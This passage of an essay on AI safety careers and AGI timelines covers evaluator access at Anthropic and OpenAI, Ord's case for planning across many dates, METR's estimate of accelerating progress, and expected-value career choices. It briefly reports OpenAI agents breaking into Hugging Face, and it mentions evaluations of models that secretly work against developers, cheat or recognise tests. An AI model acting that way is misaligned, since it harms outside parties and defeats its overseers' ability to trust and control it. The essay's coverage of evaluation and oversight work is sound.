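Coxon resigned on 8 September, Benton published his reasons on the 11th, and on the 12th Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. By the end of the month the main companies had signed an accord at the White House that included independent assessment. The order of events is weak evidence that the letter or the resignations caused these changes. Amodei had signed the letter himself, and Anthropic had asked for pacing tools before the letter appeared. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, which could have prompted both the letter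 and much of what followed. A company giving way on something its leaders had opposed would be better evidence of pressure.

The letter probably did make it less awkward for worried employees to raise the subject at work, because they could now see that senior people at rival companies also wanted the tools. But it didn't make acting on the concern safe. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

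### Outsiders with inside access

Embedded evaluators try to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to publish. Two companies promised in September to admit them, and by late November Anthropic had gone considerably further than the other towards giving them an employee's access.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access and freedom. For instance, the biosafety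 group SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the company they evaluate, with no shares in it or funding from it. The consultancy Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, pays it directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against significant commercial ties of this kind.

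OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz's account of the terms shows that this access is much narrower than an employee's.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
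| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can't use OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. All three fired researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and Transluce may return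 in early 2027 with broader access.

Redaction can also remove the information outsiders most need. METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed researchers for its November report on how fast AI development is accelerating at Anthropic, a project separate from the embedded evaluations. Anthropic then removed some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, along with the analysis of what might slow progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR said it had observed no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. Readers can't check that claim against the missing analysis, so they have to trust METR.

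Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admits that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to go faster. The second reason is good, because the details that make an explanation of what speeds up AI research informative are much the same ones that make it dangerous. A second evaluator or a government official could read the full version and confirm that the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. The redaction categories that UA.News lists for the embedded team wouldn't obviously cover an analysis of bottlenecks, so METR's next report on the subject will be a useful test of the new terms.

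### Choosing a place, and deciding when to leave

A company job is the better choice for someone whose work needs unreleased models or has to fit into the company's own systems, and who would do it much better than the next candidate. The case is stronger if timelines are short, because companies have less time to adopt outside work, and if safety staff are scarce. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to install reasonable safeguards anyway, though he thinks it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

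Working outside AI companies is better for people with an unfashionable idea that a company wouldn't let them pursue, or whose main contribution is public criticism, law or policy. They should be able to say who will use their work and when. An evaluator's job suits someone who investigates well and would worry about being silenced or compromised by equity at an AI company. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to publish unfavourable findings and say what the company withheld, and should receive no pay from the company under review. There are very few such jobs, so most people can't plan on getting one.

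Anyone who joins a company should decide beforehand what would make them leave, since "if things get bad" is easy to postpone. It is better to write down events that they could recognise, for example:

- the company continues a training run after its own safety reviewers object, and gives them no adequate answer;
- a manager moves them to work that mainly makes models more capable;
- the company forbids them to give an approved evaluator information that bears on safety;
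- the company uses their research to reassure the public about a system they think is dangerous.

A friend outside the company can keep a copy and ask about it every six months. It also helps to save enough to live on without the next batch of shares, and to avoid scheduling a review just before they vest.

An employee needn't resign the same day one of these events happens. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, a former OpenAI employee wrote that if poor security had been their reason for leaving, they would first have found out what protections existed and raised specific objections internally. Someone who does this can give a much more precise account of what went wrong if they leave, and may not need to leave if the objection succeeds.

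## The view that plans must also hold if AGI comes late

Taking a job at a frontier company this year, securing computing power for AI safety researchers and drafting rules for a pause are more valuable if AGI is close. Nobody who recommends them can be sure it is. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on threats to humanity's survival, suspects that people who work on AI safety are betting too heavily on an early date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, instead of settling on an early or late one, and should plan for every credible date.

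### Why Ord won't settle on a date

Well-informed people who have thought hard about AI still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Almost all of them have responded to the evidence by moving their dates earlier, and 10 to 20 years, once considered a short timeline, is now considered a long one. They draw on different fields, and no one person can judge all of their arguments. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates therefore has to assume that these peers hardly ever have the better judgment.

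Many of the forecasters are also very unsure. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. But he gave it about a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years.

Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a more demanding milestone than AGI. His median is 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, he gave the same median but said he couldn't rule out nine months. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic came later, in November, and is a reason to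 move some probability towards earlier dates but not to ignore the later ones.

A government minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to choose whichever date is convenient. Ord compares the minister to a mayor whose town is next to a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption, because there would be no time to build anything. But the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, or it will waste the time if the eruption comes late. The mayor shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, since they probably won't until the eruption has begun. People who find an early date convenient, perhaps because it makes their own work seem decisive, should likewise plan for a late one too.

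Ord thinks governments do far too little to prepare for early AGI, and that this is a bigger mistake than the one he sees among his colleagues. He is less sure about his colleagues' mistake because nobody knows everything they are working on.

### How a late date changes the work

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be much the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash may have destroyed some of those companies, China may have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that people should rely less on plans that suit particular officials or companies, and be more open to ideas that have no chance in today's politics. They should also be slower to compromise their principles to please whoever is in power, and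 avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. He told Wiblin that there would be no point in starting a European alternative to American AI with two years left, but with ten it could be the most important thing to do.

Some valuable work also takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners.

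Ord no longer thinks it is too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much influence, but he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. More generally, suppose a slow project is worth *S* if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, a quick one is worth *F* in either case, and *p* is the chance that AI arrives first. The slow project is better if (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *F*. It therefore needs to be more than 1.25 times as good as the quick one at Ord's *p* of 20 per cent, and more than 3.3 times as good for someone who puts *p* at 70 per cent.

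Ord further discounts slow projects because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which makes direct work today more valuable. He still guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after these discounts. That guess depends on his late median date for AGI, so people who expect AGI in 2029 should expect far fewer slow projects to remain the best option.

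Each person can prepare for only early or only late AGI, as long as the community as a whole covers both. For example, one person can write a book while another tests next year's models. Wiblin reports that Ord rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, because if everyone follows it, they all make the same bet. Funders and career advisers can do the most to prevent this, since they influence many people's choices.

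### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers how the value of work depends on when someone does it. People see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that the main danger was elsewhere, or that others would have done the work anyway. This is a reason to postpone specific research on problems that are still unclear. Ord thought that doing such research early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of doing it later.

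Other work is more valuable the earlier people do it:

- changing course, because a field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues;
- improving one's own abilities, organisation or influence, which leaves more time to use them;
- recruiting people and raising money, since an early hour spent on this could produce a hundred hours of work later;
- research that has to happen in stages, because extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

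Ord was least certain about the last of these, and he warned that a movement may lose its values or collapse if it grows too fast.

Growth is particularly sensitive to when AGI arrives. If a research community grows by a hypothetical 20 per cent a year, it will be about 1.7 times its current size after three years and 8.9 times after 12.

When Ord wrote this in 2014, surveys of experts gave medians of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, and he recommended a decade of building capacity before shifting towards specific research. That decade has passed, and researchers can now experiment on models that cheat and recognise tests, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to postpone work on those problems. It is still a good reason not to spend years on detailed rules for a technology that may look quite different in 2038. Even then, Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a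 risk is real or gives the subject academic credibility.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more sceptical of short timelines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's economic effects will come slowly even if its methods improve very quickly, because a new method has little effect until someone turns it into a useful product and organisations learn to use it.

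Putting AI to use takes time at each step. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and learning, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Companies also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which AI may have to learn separately at each one. People then have to reorganise their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, and large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. People also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where errors can do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

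Ord raised a related doubt in his interview with Wiblin. A superintelligent system straight out of a data centre might be like a brilliant new graduate, who could do any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. Gaining the necessary experience might take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

Economic data gave the sceptics some support in the first half of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But these figures are weak evidence about safety because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July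 didn't depend on such adoption either.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly, and argues that people should prepare for risks even if they aren't immediate. The most important disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which a company could achieve internally before other organisations had changed at all. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and says people should take that possibility seriously. METR's November estimate makes such a break seem less remote, though a doubling of pace isn't yet one.

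### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if their own assumptions prove wrong. They think nobody can give meaningful probabilities for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models.

*AI as Normal Technology* mostly recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. It lists measures expected to help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reporting, technical expertise in government and better defences against known threats. It opposes restrictions on who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on releasing model weights. It argues that such rules would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a model leaked or training became much cheaper.

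By 2026 they accepted that limited restrictions could give defenders time to prepare, but they expected only a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones. They would use that time to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

Resilience doesn't remove the conflict between the two views. Releasing open models would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but nobody could recall the weights if a model turned out to be capable of a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this and call the tension "inescapable". Resilience also assumes that people will still be in charge after the shock, so it would help with a wave of cyberattacks but do little about the accident Christiano fears, which would leave nobody able to respond.

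### What both camps accept

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The discussion led to a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three authors of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They all support the following:

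- Invest in alignment research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build safeguards that would work even if alignment fails.
- Don't give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors assess models during and at the end of training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
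- Build enough expertise in government to follow the industry and evaluate models.
- Help AI spread through the economy, which brings benefits and lets people learn about its risks.
- Watch for rapid AI progress in secret, and make sure that information about capabilities and safety incidents reaches the public quickly.

Agreement between people with different forecasts is better evidence of robustness than agreement among people who share one. Each camp has thought hardest about the future it expects and is the most likely to notice if a measure would do harm there. *AI 2027* argues that audits would help if AI research accelerates dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think they would help if AI spreads slowly. A government can therefore require audits without first deciding which forecast is right.

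But the two sides agree only that these measures would help, not on how much. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential for AGI because it predicts that other safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment useful but put more trust in the other safeguards. The statement also proposes no limits on how fast companies develop AI.

This agreement is also weaker evidence about very early dates. The three *AI 2027* authors had median forecasts for AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time, and everyone who signed thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A law on audits might do a lot of good by 2033 but come too late if AGI arrives in 2027. Agreement among researchers is also not enough to get a law passed. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety research, even though both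 camps wanted all three.

### Plans that suit only one date

Some plans seem sensible only to someone who is confident about when AGI will arrive. These plans often have a more modest version that would be useful whether AGI comes early or late.

| Plan | When it fails | A more robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training newcomers so that experienced staff can do urgent work | AGI comes in 2038 and the field has too few people | Keep courses that prepare people within months, and some longer training |
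| Rely entirely on an international treaty | AGI comes in 2028, before negotiators finish | Pass national rules now while specialists work on the treaty |
| Design everything for the current US government and leading companies | AGI comes after they have lost power | Develop methods and draft laws that their successors could also use |
| Regulate only when AI's effects appear in economic statistics | Dangerous AI appears inside a company first | Collect evidence from inside companies now |

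Treaty work is worth starting even if it may finish too late, because verification needs a lot of thought. Ord's example is how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were destroying bombers. They cut the planes in half on the runway and pulled the halves apart so the other side's spy planes could see. People are unlikely to think of such ideas in an afternoon, and Ord complains that many who call AI verification impossible have given it less than a day's thought.

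People who expect AGI soon have a strong reply in favor of preparing for early dates. If they prepare for 2028 and nothing happens, they can turn to slower work in 2029, but if they prepare for 2038 and AGI comes in 2028, they may get no second chance. Ord grants that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it concerns the period when society will be least prepared.

But putting off slow work reduces its benefit. At the growth rate used earlier, someone who joins the field in 2029 has grown into 5.2 people by 2038, compared with 8.9 for someone who joins in 2026, so the three-year delay loses about 42 per cent of the benefit. That is much better than being wholly unprepared in 2028, which justifies giving early dates extra attention but not abandoning slow work. Campaigners who have spent three years telling everyone that AGI would arrive by 2028 may also find lost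 credibility harder to recover than lost time.

People may also never make the switch. When Jurkovic reviewed his list, his date for AGI was at least as far away as when he wrote it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not." Someone who always expects AGI within a few years will reject slow projects every year, even if AGI turns out to be 12 years away. A funder can avoid this by committing a fixed share of its money to slow projects now and reconsidering the share only on dates chosen in advance.

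## How likely an early date is, and how much it should count

How much of a budget or a career to commit to an early AGI date depends on how likely that date is and how much finished work would change the outcome if AGI did arrive then. People argue far more about the probability than about the effect of the work, although a change in either can reverse the decision. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of each other, mostly because of one report.

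### How the forecasts moved

Jurkovic's 2024 list assumed a median AGI date of the end of 2027, and in February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029. On 13 November, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), he gave a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, assuming nobody intervenes to slow development. Superintelligence should come no earlier than AGI, so his implied AGI date moved at least a year and a half earlier in nine months.

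The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model gave later dates than its *AI 2027* scenario, and Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the revised outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. By April 2026 the group had shortened its timelines. *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence that month was 2030, and that he gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

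Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group was less sure about AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, and gave it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

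| Published | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Jurkovic | AGI | Median end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Nearer 2034 |
| February 2026 | Jurkovic | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Median 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
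| 13 November 2026 | Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |

The rows cover different events, so they don't show changes in a single forecast. But anyone who had changed their career plans after each revision would have done so at least twice in two years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Both November forecasts rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees.

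Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The central result was that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

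The result depends partly on three unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and METR included them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

The figure also depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The last column below shows what each figure would mean for a gain of 30 points, which would have taken two years at the earlier pace. The 30 points is an invented number, because nobody knows how many points separate today's models from one that can replace AI researchers.

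| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Months to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 1.0 | 24 |
| Lowest result from other methods | 1.1 | 22 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 | 14 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 13 |
| Highest result from other methods | 2.9 | 8 |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives two explanations METR considered for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

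METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, though 凤凰网 notes that the public version omits the evidence for this. Factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. AI was still mainly assisting researchers, not working alone.

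There are good reasons to think 1.9 overstates the change. The index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But the figure could also be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. Infobae reports that METR concluded that no bottleneck would prevent this within 12 months, but METR was not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

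Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Seeing it might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some disagreements. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of the conclusions, but wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

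Two weeks later, METR published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Jurkovic works at METR and co-wrote the study, so his November forecast isn't an independent opinion on METR's findings.

### From faster progress to a date

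To turn METR's estimate into a date, Lifland and colleagues first work out how much AI alone is speeding up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up research by this much until about five months later.

Speeding up progress 1.7 times takes more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't create more of it. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for instance, their output would have to rise almost threefold.

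The next stage is to extrapolate, which Lifland and colleagues do in several ways:

| What they extrapolate | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
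| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but this is weaker support for them than it seems, because all of the methods rely on METR's study of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its employees report about themselves. If fast progress on well-specified tests doesn't carry over to research that is harder to judge, several of these dates will be too early.

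The full model's date deserves particular caution. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. That surprise is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues kept the same model and discarded the runs that didn't match the November figure. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that their post, written quickly, might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

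Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt now thinks the current speed-up matches the one in the *AI 2027* story at about March 2027, and Jurkovic cites this in arguing that superintelligence is probably less than two years away. Even if that comparison is right, real progress may not follow the pace of the rest of the story.

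Naam disputes the extrapolations. He compares the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI, at 80 per cent reliability, with the length that *AI 2027* and METR's trend would predict. He finds that the real figure grew much more slowly between June and October. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them, whereas real research is messy. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, so his criticism doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's staff see much smaller gains in their ordinary work.

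Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as it can on METR's standard set if the work is easy to check, but only a half or a third as long on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. This implies a gap of 40 to 60 times between easy-to-check work and the work companies do. Redwood saw no rapid growth in the gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal ones, while Naam thinks that reality is falling further behind the forecasts. If he is right, forecasters who base a date on benchmarks will have to keep postponing it, whereas a stable gap would mean only a fixed delay.

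The acceleration may also have come from gains that companies can't repeat. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers this explanation for an earlier burst of progress. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. A company that makes one such jump gets future capabilities early but can't keep increasing model size at that rate. Todd thought this explanation more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI sped up its own development. METR's later finding about computing power counts against his view, although readers can't check that finding.

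wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, claims that AI progress no longer looks exponential once one controls for how much companies invest. On this view, a fall in investment could delay AGI by many years. But investment in computing power can't explain an acceleration that occurred without faster growth in computing power, if METR is right about that.

### Forecasts of a much later date

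*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), based on a survey in April and May, gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. These dates are for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median member thought 80 per cent likely. A typical panellist therefore gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, half of that 80 per cent.

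The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. A company could automate its AI research years before AI outperformed good professionals in every office job. The survey also took place about six months before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Still, many people on the panel study AI for a living, and preferring the latest post isn't a good enough reason to ignore them.

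Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave dates between the two extremes. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Those figures also predate METR's report.

One way to combine such views is to weight each group's estimate by how much you trust that group. Suppose one group puts the chance of AGI within three years at 85 per cent and the other puts it at 10 per cent. (Both numbers are invented, though they roughly fit the AI Futures Project and the expert panel.) Someone who finds the groups equally credible should put the chance at about 48 per cent. Someone who gives the early group a one in seven chance of being right should still put it at about 21 per cent. So a person can think the argument for 2027 is probably wrong and still have good reason to prepare for AGI arriving then.

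Forecasts that assume no slowdown also need to be adjusted for the chance of one. If AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within three years without a slowdown, and there is a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45 per cent. Anyone who expects calls for a pause, such as Christiano's, to succeed should therefore use a later date in personal plans than in warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

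### Combining probability with leverage

To compare two plans, one can multiply three quantities for each period in which AGI might arrive, then add up the results:

V(a) = Σ *p*(t) × *L*(t) × *W*(a, t)

V(a) is the value of plan *a*. For each period *t*, *p* is the probability that AGI arrives then, *L* is the leverage of a unit of finished work if it does, and *W* is how much work the plan will have finished in time.

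For example, someone might be choosing between taking a safety job now, doing a research degree first, and taking the job while studying part-time. The degree takes several years but makes their later work much better. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | AGI within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Work finished: job now | 2 | 5 | 8 |
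| Work finished: degree first | 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Work finished: job with part-time study | 1.6 | 6 | 10 |

If the three periods have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, taking the job now is worth (0.5 × 3 × 2) + (0.3 × 1 × 5) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 8), or 5.3. The same calculation with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent gives 4.8.

| Plan | Value at 50% for an early date | Value at 20% | Largest regret |
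|---|---|---|---|
| Job now | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Degree first | 4.25 | 5.9 | 1.05 |
| Job with part-time study | 5.2 | 5.36 | 0.54 |

The job has the highest value under the early forecast, and the degree has the highest value under the later one. Part-time study is never more than 0.54 below the best plan, while the job and the degree can each fall about twice as far short. That makes part-time study the robust choice for someone who can't decide which forecast to believe. If the probabilities move steadily from one forecast to the other, it also has the highest value whenever the chance of an early date is between about 31 and 45 per cent.

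Leverage matters just as much. If a unit of work does equal good in every period, the degree is the best plan even with a 50 per cent chance of an early date, scoring 5.15 to the job's 4.1. The next table shows how high the leverage for an early date must be for each plan to be best, with the leverage of the two later periods still at 1 and 0.5.

| Chance of an early date | Degree first | Job with part-time study | Job now |
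|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.3 | 1.3 to 2.5 | Above 2.5 |
| 20% | Below 5.5 | 5.5 to 10 | Above 10 |

Two people who both give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within three years can therefore reasonably choose opposite plans. Evidence that raised one person's estimate of early leverage from 1 to 3 would change their decision without changing their timeline.

Ryan Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends a simpler version of this calculation. Kidd had met many newcomers who adopted short timelines and dropped everything for projects that might pay off quickly, although they often lacked the skills to contribute much so soon. He suggests that they write down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then multiply probability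 by impact and work towards the plan with the highest score. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and the tilde means "roughly".)

Applying Kidd's rule strictly can never lead to a compromise, because the rule covers one date at a time. With probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent, someone following it would choose the degree. Part-time study comes out ahead in the full sum, by 5.28 to 5.08, because it does fairly well at every date. Kidd partly corrects for this by advising people who dislike risk to blend their plans. He also warns them not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already prefer.

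### Whether early work has more leverage

A common argument for giving early dates more weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. A commenter on Kidd's post thought it more useful to be one of 300 researchers than one of 1,500. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, an early researcher would contribute five times as much as a later one.

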